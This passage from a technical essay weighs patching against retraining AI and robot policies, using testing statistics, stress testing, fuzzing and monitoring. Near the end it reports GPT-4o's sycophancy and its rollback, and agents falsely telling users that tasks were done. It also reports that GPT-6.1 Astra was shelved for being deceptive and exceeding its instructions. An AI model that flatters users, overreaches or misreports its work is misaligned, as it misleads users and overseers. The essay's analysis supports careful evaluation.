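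All of the randomness came from the policy's own choices. When Sheng and colleagues also fixed these choices with the seed, three repeats of 100 hammer scenes gave identical results. They left the choices random in the main experiment because a deployed policy is random too. They also found that the unpatched policy's success rate varied by 14.5 points across eleven launches of the same test with identical code. Developers should therefore run the patched and unpatched policies in the same session instead of comparing a new score with one from an earlier session.

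Whether a patch pays off depends on how well the policy already works. Let $b$ be the old success rate, $\rho$ the share of old failures that the patch rescues, and $\beta$ the share of old successes that it breaks. Then

$$\text{net gain} = \rho(1-b) - \beta b$$

A patch that rescues 40% of failures and breaks 10% of successes raises the success rate by 15 points if the policy originally succeeds half the time, but lowers it by 5 points if the policy originally succeeds 90% of the time. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports this pattern in AI agents. In one of its analyses, interventions rescued 7 tasks and broke 11, and the harm was concentrated where the agents usually succeeded.

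Most deployed policies succeed much more often than they fail. The delivery robot succeeds on 98% of journeys, so a patch improves its overall success rate only if it fixes failing journeys at more than 49 times the rate at which it breaks successful ones. The detour patch fixes 92% of failing journeys and breaks 1.5% of successful ones, which raises the overall success rate only slightly, to about 98.4%.

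### How many episodes does a test need?

If a failure occurs with probability $p$ per journey, the chance of missing it in $n$ journeys is $(1-p)^n$. To reduce that chance to 5%, developers need $n \approx 3/p$ journeys, or about 30,000 for a failure that happens once in 10,000 journeys.

Comparing two versions takes more data relative to the failure rate. Suppose the developers accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each version then needs about

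$$n \approx 7.85 \cdot \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

episodes.

| Aim | Where episodes start | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| See one failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 | Start of journey | 30,000 |
| See the same failure, if it only ever follows the detour | Junction A | 6,000 |
| Tell 2.0% from 1.6% | Start of journey | 17,300 per version |
| Tell 10% from 8%, the same difference | Junction A | 3,200 per version |
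| Tell 10% from 15%, the worse case | Junction A | 680 per version |
| Tell 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 | Start of journey | 235,000 per version |

Starting at the junction saves so much because only about 3,500 of the 17,300 full journeys reach it, and the patch can't affect the others. The failure rate after the detour is also the $Q(A,\text{detour})$ term in the performance difference lemma. But the starting states have to match those in which patched robots arrive, including their speed and the time of day. Episodes that start at the junction also can't reveal a patch that triggers by mistake three streets away, so developers still need some full journeys and a trigger log.

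Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, branched each run at the exact state where the intervention acts. They gave a language-model agent outdated information in the middle of a household task, then continued the run twice, once with a fresh look at the room and once without. Both branches had the same history, so any difference in the outcome came from the fresh look. They repeated this after different delays and used the results to train a rule for when to intervene. On new tasks, the rule raised successes from 211 to 220 of 300 episodes, and it never intervened when the agent's information was correct.

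Pairing can also reduce the number of episodes, but only if the two versions usually agree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that pairs with the same outcome carry no information about which version is better. With $n$ pairs, of which a share $p_{\text{disc}}$ disagree, the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time is about

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{disc}}}{n}}$$

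At the junction, 3.28% of pairs disagree, so detecting the difference of 0.4 points takes 16,100 pairs, almost as many as without pairing. If every robot that fails in B would also have failed at A, perhaps because of a dirty camera, only 0.4% of pairs would disagree, and about 2,000 pairs would be enough.

These numbers are hard to reach with physical robots. *PhAIL* (2026) calculates that detecting a difference of five points takes 600 to 1,500 runs per policy and object. Sequential tests let developers check the results after each trial and stop once the answer is clear. With an ordinary test, repeated checks would raise the risk of a false result. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) reports that its sequential test needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods.

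Tests that are too small can also lead developers to discard good patches. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), an automatic rule undid an edit if the robot did clearly worse than with the best version so far. The rule undid 18% of edits overall, but 37% on a task where a drop of two objects out of eight was enough to trigger it. Some of those edits were probably undone because of bad luck in the test.

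### Searching for rare failures

Instead of waiting for a rare failure, developers can have a program search for one. In *falsification*, the program varies the starting conditions and disturbances to make the system break a formal rule. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way to break it. The program acts as an adversary that chooses disturbances $x_t$, such as a gust of wind or another driver's turn, and reinforcement learning maximizes its score:

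$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) + \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, so unlikely disturbances lower the adversary's score. $R_E$ is a reward for causing a failure, and $d$ is how far the run stayed from a failure, so the adversary can see whether it is getting closer. Researchers still use the method. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), on ships and other vessels, gives weather and sensor noise as examples of disturbances.

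A version in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) suits patched policies especially well. It runs the old and new systems in two simulators with the same seeds and rewards the adversary when only the new system fails. The researchers used it on a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, with the existing system, TCAS, as the baseline. ACAS X was safer overall, with 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions in large simulations, but the search still found near-collisions that only ACAS X allowed in 10 of 2,700 encounters. A search in the opposite direction found near-collisions that only TCAS allowed in 22 encounters.

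One cause was a deliberate trade-off. ACAS X warns pilots later than TCAS does to avoid unnecessary alerts, but this sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. ACAS X is a new system, not a patch, and all the cases found were very unlikely in practice. But the search showed its designers which situations had become worse, and they could not have learned this from the overall improvement alone.

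*Fuzzing* makes small changes to many existing test cases and keeps the changes that look promising. Kang and colleagues gave five fuzzers and plain random testing 12 hours each. On the two-legged walker, random testing found about 8,000 crashes and the most productive fuzzer, MDPFuzz, found about 11,900. In CARLA, a driving simulator, random testing averaged 157 crashes and MDPFuzz averaged 291, though MDPFuzz's results varied widely between repeats. MDPFuzz's crashes in CARLA fell into only two groups of similar behaviour, compared with about six for random testing, so a larger count doesn't mean wider coverage. Different fuzzers also rarely found crashes from the same starting cases.

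Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned the walker on the crashes from each fuzzer and repeated the searches. The table shows how the number of crashes changed.

| Fuzzer that supplied the repair data | Same fuzzer | MDPFuzz | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +30.7% | +15.1% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +26.1% | +47.8% |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −19.5% | −10.7% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −6.7% | −17.5% |

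A developer who used QDFuzz both to repair the walker and to test the repair would have reported a large improvement, even though the other two searches found more crashes after the repair than before it. These figures have no error margins, so the smaller changes may mean little. Developers should test a repair with a different search from the one that supplied the examples used to make it.

Some generated cases, such as a course with a gap too wide to cross, are impossible for any policy. Kang and colleagues therefore counted a crash only if another well-trained policy completed the same case. Developers testing a patch can use the unpatched policy for this check. If it completes a case where the patched one crashes, the case is solvable and the failure is new.

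### What searches and proofs miss

A search that finds no failures may have missed some. Formal reachability analysis, which flagged the possible collision in Car2D, can show that a failure is impossible in the model. To look for failures that a patch has moved, developers could start the analysis from every state in which the patch may return control to the policy.

Both methods struggle when a case has many dimensions. Each driving case in Kang and colleagues' experiment had 66 numbers, and the fuzzers could vary 63 of them. Even two settings for each would give about nine billion billion combinations, and no method ran more than about 2,400 tests in 12 hours. Some searches use a fast model trained to predict which cases are likely to fail. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) found that this speeds up the search, but that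 a poor initial model can slow it down in complex systems. Proofs scale even worse, as Scarbro and Mangal found with their shield.

A search or proof also covers only the simulated world. The ACAS X simulations, for instance, assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a simulator can be accurate on average and wrong about extremes. In its small example about network delays, the simulated average is fairly close to the real one (16.6 versus 20.3), but the delay exceeded in only 5% of cases is 28.4 in the simulator and 42.5 in reality. Displaced failures tend to be rare, so developers need to check the simulator on rare events as well as typical ones.

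A search, like a shield, misses harms that nobody has specified. *Differential testing* can help people notice them. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes this method as running successive versions of a system on the same inputs and flagging any difference in behaviour, whether or not it breaks a rule. At the junction, it would list every journey that now uses the side street, and a person who knows the area could then notice the school there. The list may be very long after a weight edit, and most of the differences will be harmless.

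### Monitoring after release

Even a careful test can miss rare failures. If 30,000 test journeys pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 10,000, and a fleet that makes 1,000 journeys a day would then average one failure every ten days. For each journey, developers should record the software version, where the patch triggered, what the policy would have done without it, and what happened afterwards. They also need to record how often robots meet the situation the patch targets and handle it well. Outsiders lacked this figure for Waymo's school bus update.

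A log of when a patch triggers is useful but easy to misread. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), a monitor watches a simulated robot arm and moves the arm back when it predicts failure. Only 29 failures in 30,000 episodes occurred without a trigger, so the monitor missed few failures. But the log doesn't show how many of the interrupted episodes would have succeeded anyway. Changes in the trigger rate over time are more informative. If the override at A triggered on 20% of test journeys and now triggers on 30%, either the robots are taking different routes or the patch is now reacting to something else.

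Kang and colleagues trained a classifier to warn of crashes while the walker was still running. It was usually more than 95% accurate, even on crashes found by a different fuzzer, and in most tests it gave false alarms on fewer than 1% of safe samples. But the crash samples were the last 25 steps before a fall, when it may be too late to recover. False alarms would also add up over an episode. An episode of 300 steps contains twelve 25-step stretches, so with a 1% false alarm rate for each, about 11% of safe episodes would set off an alarm if the errors were independent.

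Developers also shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of whether it succeeded. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested AI agents that used online services, such as a calendar, after the meaning of some commands had changed. Agents with experience of the old version succeeded in 23% of tasks, compared with 63% for agents with no experience. The services accepted the outdated commands, and the agents told users that the tasks were done. Monitoring has to check the result, for example whether invited guests appear in the calendar entry.

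The best way to compare the two versions after release is to give the new one to a random half of the fleet. A fleet that makes 1,000 journeys a day would need about five weeks to tell a rate of 2.0% from one of 1.6%. If the old failure can injure people, the company can't responsibly keep the old version on the road for that long. It could instead compare two patches, such as one that takes the detour and one that waits for a gap in the traffic.

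### Why past failures make an incomplete test

Software developers usually keep a test for every bug they have fixed and run the whole collection, called a *regression suite*, on each new version so that old failures don't return unnoticed. But if the suite contains only cases in which the old version failed, it can't reveal new failures, which are cases in which the old version succeeded and the new one fails.

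At junction A, the suite would consist of the 200 failed journeys. If each test ends once the robot is past the junction, the patch passes all 200. If the tests run to the end of the journey, 16 robots fail in B, which gives the developers a hint. The suite would still miss the 144 failures among journeys that used to go well.

Adding a sample of successful journeys helps only if the patched robot can choose its own route in the simulator. Many companies test new software on recorded camera images because that is quick and cheap. But those recordings show the street beyond junction A, where the old robots went, and contain no images of B.

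## When is retraining necessary?

When developers find that a patch has moved a failure elsewhere, they have to choose between a better patch and retraining. Retraining is necessary when no patch can correct the failure but a different policy could. Sometimes neither helps, and the developers have to change the sensors or where the system operates.

### When a patch is not enough

No safe action remains 24 metres from the broken-down van, so a patch or retraining has to change what the car does further back. If slowing down at one earlier point is enough, a patch can do that. If the car needs a different speed along the whole approach, the patch becomes a second driving policy for that road, and developers would do better to retrain the first one. If the car can't avoid failure even from where it starts, more training won't help, and it needs a different starting point or better brakes.

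A patch also fails if the system can't distinguish two situations that need different actions. Suppose glare makes red and green lights look identical to a delivery robot's camera, and 40% of these lights are red. Any rule that uses only that image, whether it comes from a patch or from retraining, has to treat the lights all alike, so it gives the right action at most 60% of the time. The robot needs more information, which could come from a better camera, a memory of what the light showed a moment ago, or a signal from the traffic system.

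The camera may also record the difference, but the network's first layers discard it. Editing the later layers can't recover it, because they receive identical inputs. Retraining the first layers might. To find out which problem they have, developers can train a small classifier to predict the colour of the light, first from the image and then from the activity inside the network.

Retraining may be necessary when two repairs conflict. The controllers that Kresse and colleagues repaired take one fixed action in each cell. Suppose a cell covers every position just in front of a lamp post, and the robot should steer left from one half of the cell and right from the other. If no earlier action keeps the robot out of that cell, the developers need smaller cells and therefore a new controller. In an ordinary network, repairs can conflict because they change the same weights. If Sotoudeh and Thakur's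 method proves that no change to one layer makes every repair, the developers have to try another layer or retrain.

If an override triggers at most steps, as in one of the docking experiments, the developers are in effect running a second policy. Each trigger can also use up time or other resources, whereas a round of retraining uses them only once. At junction A, a three-minute detour on 20% of 1,000 daily journeys takes up ten hours of robot time a day. But a high trigger rate isn't always a reason to retrain, since a mask that removes impossible moves from a game may act at every step and do no harm.

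Developers can easily miss the damage from successive edits to a language model if they compare each version only with the one before. If every edit breaks 0.5% of the remaining correct answers, each comparison shows only a small loss, but after 20 edits the model has lost about 9.5% of its original correct answers. Developers can measure the total loss by comparing each version with the original, and they can decide in advance how much they will accept before they retrain.

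The strongest reason to retrain is a fault in the reward or the training data. Suppose a delivery robot loses a point for each second of delay and nothing for a near miss. It may learn to brush past pedestrians, cut corners and cross in small gaps. Developers can patch each of these habits, but the reward still favours haste, so a policy that keeps learning may find another way to save time. A frozen policy won't develop new habits, but its haste can still cause trouble in situations the patches don't cover. If several different-looking failures all raise the same score, developers should correct the reward before they retrain, because a new policy trained on the old reward will probably learn to hurry too.

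### The case against retraining

Nie, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Teach and Grow*, call the burden of repeated training cycles a *retraining tax*. Each cycle requires new data, another training run and a check of everything the policy could already do, and there is more to check with every skill the robot gains. If a robot drops an unfamiliar bowl, retraining spreads the correction across all the weights instead of producing a separate bowl-handling skill that a person could inspect or reuse.

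Collecting enough training data is especially hard in robotics. Language models could learn from text that people had already written for other purposes, but most robot data doesn't exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator. Physical conditions also combine, so ten object positions, ten camera angles and ten kinds of lighting make 1,000 combinations. Data that includes each position, angle and kind of lighting can still leave out most of those combinations.

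Retraining also changes the policy globally and can introduce new failures. Fine-tuning left Kresse and colleagues' cruise controllers provably safe, but retraining with STLGym made some controllers much worse. In the five language-model updates that Sheng and Lu tested on Python problems, the updated model failed more than 5% of the problems that the old model had solved. Some of these failures may have been random, because a model that samples its answers can fail a problem it solved before even without an update.

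Patches can cause just as many new failures, as the hammer edit did. But an override on a frozen policy is easier to test because it affects only the journeys in which it triggers. A weight edit needs almost as much testing as retraining does.

For a large language model, that can be a lot of testing. OpenAI checked its GPT-6 Astra model against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, from earlier rounds of testing. It also ran new automated attacks and a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool.

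### Retraining with the shield on

Several options are less drastic than training a new policy from scratch and deploying it immediately. One is to retrain with the safety filter in place, as *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* recommends. The same filter can be used with any number of policies, as long as the environment and the list of forbidden failures stay the same. If the filter is sound, developers don't have to prove again after each training run that those failures can't occur, but they still have to test for everything the filter doesn't cover.

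The filter can also speed up training. In one task, a simulated car had to follow a circle quickly inside a square wall, and the policy learned much faster with the stricter of the two filters because fewer attempts ended in crashes. The filter made less difference in the other task, where the car could often drive to its goal without coming near an obstacle.

If a policy fails in situations its override leads it into, retraining with the override switched on gives it practice in those situations. A robot that trains with the detour at junction A switched on passes through side street B and can learn to handle it. The developers then have to keep the override on, because the new policy may depend on it.

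### Adding data around the failure

Developers can also collect new training examples specifically from states where the policy fails. Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCoEvo*, had an AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, do this for simulated household and tabletop robots. Each round had four steps:

1. *Sort the failures.* The policy attempts its tasks, and the agent groups a sample of the failures into types. For example, a two-armed robot may get stuck because both hands are full.
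2. *Write recovery programs.* For each type, the agent writes one program that detects the failure and another that recovers from it. A recovery program has to work on at least 70% of a separate set of failure states.
3. *Generate examples.* The agent varies the recorded failure states, for instance by moving an object, and runs the recovery program from each. It keeps only the successful recoveries. Some start shortly before the failure, so that the policy can learn to avoid it.
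4. *Train the policy.* The researchers fine-tune the policy on equal parts of its original demonstrations and the new recoveries. The original demonstrations help to prevent forgetting.

Like DAgger, this method trains the policy on states the policy itself reaches, but a program replaces the human expert. The table shows how often the policies succeeded without the agent's help.

| Test suite | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
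|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, 50 tabletop tasks | 79% | 90% | 93% |
| RoboCasa, 10 kitchen tasks | 79% | 88% | 91% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, 6 household tasks | 23% | 29% | 34% |

On RoboTwin, the policy originally recovered from 18% of the targeted failures by itself. After one round, it recovered from 54%.

On RoboTwin, failures outside the targeted types rose from 2.1% of runs to 4.0% after the first round of training, even though total failures fell by half. With 2,500 runs per test, chance is an unlikely explanation. The training may have caused new failures, but a robot that gets past one obstacle also has more opportunities to fail later. In a meat-canning task, the improved policy took the jar out of the cupboard more reliably and then had trouble opening it. The detectors may also have missed old failures that now looked slightly different. After a second round with revised detectors, failures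 outside the targeted types fell to 1.7%.

The mix of failures changed so much after retraining that the first detectors became outdated. They had correctly classified at least 94% of the original policies' failures, but only 54% to 72% of the retrained policies' failures. A runtime override written for an old policy could become outdated in the same way, so developers should review existing patches whenever they retrain.

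Qi and colleagues also compared different kinds of added data on one task, picking up rubbish. The score in the table is the average share of the task's goals the robot had achieved by the end of a run.

| Added training data | Score | Complete successes, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 17 |
| Successful runs not aimed at failures | 0.64 | 14 |
| Recoveries, with a separate program for each failure | 0.27 | 8 |
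| Recoveries, with one program for each type of failure | 0.76 | 20 |
| The same, with varied failure states | 0.84 | 23 |

Adding more ordinary data did not help. Training on recoveries generated by a separate program for each failure made the policy much worse, probably because the programs gave it inconsistent solutions to similar problems. If the 40 test cases were the same before and after this training, at least nine of the 17 earlier successes must have become failures. With the full method, successes rose from 17 to 23. Forty runs are too few to show that this improvement is real, although the full method also did better on the scores and the other tests.

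All these experiments took place in simulators, where the recovery programs had exact object positions. A developer who can't recreate a failure in a simulator would need people to demonstrate the recoveries, which brings back much of the work that the programs avoided.

### Separate skills

Nie and colleagues aim to avoid retraining by storing each new skill outside the weights, as a *Skill Block*. A person demonstrates a task a few times, and an AI agent works out the goal of each step, when the skill applies, how to check the result and how to recover from failure. The robot recalculates its grip and path for each new scene. With fixed weights, the system averaged 99.9% success on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and 92.4% on a harder version with seven kinds of disturbance.

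Developers can correct one block without changing the others, which avoids the problem of shared weights. A block can still leave the robot in a position where the next one fails, and the agent may choose a new block for a task it doesn't suit. Checking the result after each block should catch many of these errors. Nie and colleagues suggest measuring whether old skills still work as the library grows, which would directly test whether changes cause failures elsewhere.

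The agent reasons and calls tools repeatedly, so it uses more computation than a trained policy. The proposed solution is to let a faster policy carry out familiar skills and, later, to train such a policy on the agent's successful runs. Developers would then have to do some of the work of retraining, though they would already have the data.

### Rolling back GPT-4o

If an update introduced a failure, developers can *roll back* to the previous version. They lose the update's improvements and get the old faults back, but they are already familiar with those faults.

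OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the update on 25 April 2025. Two days later, it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

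The prompt change was a patch that may have seemed at first to address the cause. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, found that the original prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. He also quotes OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin, who blamed the original prompt and called the new one an "antidote".

In its fuller account, OpenAI puts more of the blame on training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. If this is right, the new prompt did not remove the cause, and another model trained with the same rewards could have flattered users too. OpenAI rolled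 back the update so soon after changing the prompt that nobody can tell from this episode how well the prompt would have worked by itself.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. A rollback was therefore safer than a patch, because OpenAI had no established test to show that a patch had worked but already knew how the old version behaved with a very large number of users.

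Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model with goals so different from those it had intended. Rolling back such a model takes it out of use, but the developer still has to work out how to train a better one. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its core training techniques and add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

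### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can also restrict where a faulty system operates, as Waymo did on freeways, or not release it at all.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized scope and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

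OpenAI had recently made progress on the first of these. Its safety report on GPT-6 Astra described the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, after changes to both the pre-training data and the grading in reinforcement learning. If GPT-6 Astra is the predecessor in question, the next model lost some of that progress, which would show that good behaviour doesn't automatically carry over from one version to the next.

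A patch for these two faults would also have been hard to check. An override can stop an unauthorized action only if it recognizes the action, which is harder when the model misreports what it has done. But Jain's reported reasons concern only the model's behaviour, so the decision isn't evidence that OpenAI tried a patch and failed.

OpenAI released a later model in November, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). The release alone doesn't show whether OpenAI had repaired GPT-6.1 Astra or retrained from an earlier version. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agrees with the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

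### A decision procedure

Developers can work through these questions in order:

1. *Can the system still avoid the failure when the patch acts?* If not, move the patch earlier. If no earlier point works, keep the system out of that situation.
2. *Does the policy have the information it needs?* If not, add a sensor, a memory or another source, or retrain the layers that discard the information.
3. *Does the reward or the data favour the failure?* If so, correct it and retrain. A patch, a restriction or a rollback can reduce the harm in the meantime.
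4. *Does the patch lower the total failure rate?* If not, switch it off.
5. *Are its lasting costs acceptable?* These include delays, unnecessary interventions and damage to unrelated performance. If they are acceptable, keep the patch and monitor it.
6. *Would data from the failing states be enough?* If so, add it to the old training data. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, retrain on a broader set of situations.

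At junction A, the robot can still avoid the failure. In this example, it has the information it needs and its reward is sound, so the fourth question is the first difficult one. The table compares the options for the two possible failure rates in side street B. It assumes that targeted training halves the failure rate where it is focused and causes no failures elsewhere. The first round of RoboCoEvo roughly halved total failures on RoboTwin.

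| Option | Total failure rate if B fails 8% of the time | Total failure rate if B fails 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Wait at A for a long gap | 0% | 0% |
| Refuse deliveries that pass through A | 0%, but 20% of deliveries lost | 0%, but 20% of deliveries lost |
| Detour through B | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Detour, after training on B | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| No detour, after training on A | 1.0% | 1.0% |

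If the robot can wait for a long gap without an unacceptable delay, waiting is the best patch at either failure rate, and retraining isn't necessary. But suppose the junction is so busy that long gaps almost never occur.

At 8%, the detour reduces failures, so the developers can keep it while they collect data from B. Training on that data would lower the total further, to 0.8%, but it could also cause failures on the 80% of journeys that never reach A. If the new policy fails on a share $\epsilon$ of those journeys, the total failure rate becomes

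$$0.008 + 0.8\,\epsilon$$

Once $\epsilon$ exceeds 1%, the retrained policy is worse than the old one with the detour.

At 15%, the developers should switch the detour off immediately. They should then collect training data at A rather than in B, because halving the failures at A gives a lower total than halving those in B. If they can't accept a 2.0% failure rate, they have to refuse deliveries through A until the new policy is ready. Retraining is necessary to resume those deliveries. The new policy improves on the unpatched one if it fails on fewer than 1.25% of the journeys that never reach A.

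The old policy never failed on those other journeys, so the developers can check for serious damage with fairly few test journeys. About 300 journeys without a failure would rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, and about 240 would rule out 1.25%. These results would show only that new failures haven't cancelled the benefit of retraining. To show with the same confidence that the new failure rate on those journeys is below 0.1%, the developers would need about 3,000 journeys without a failure.
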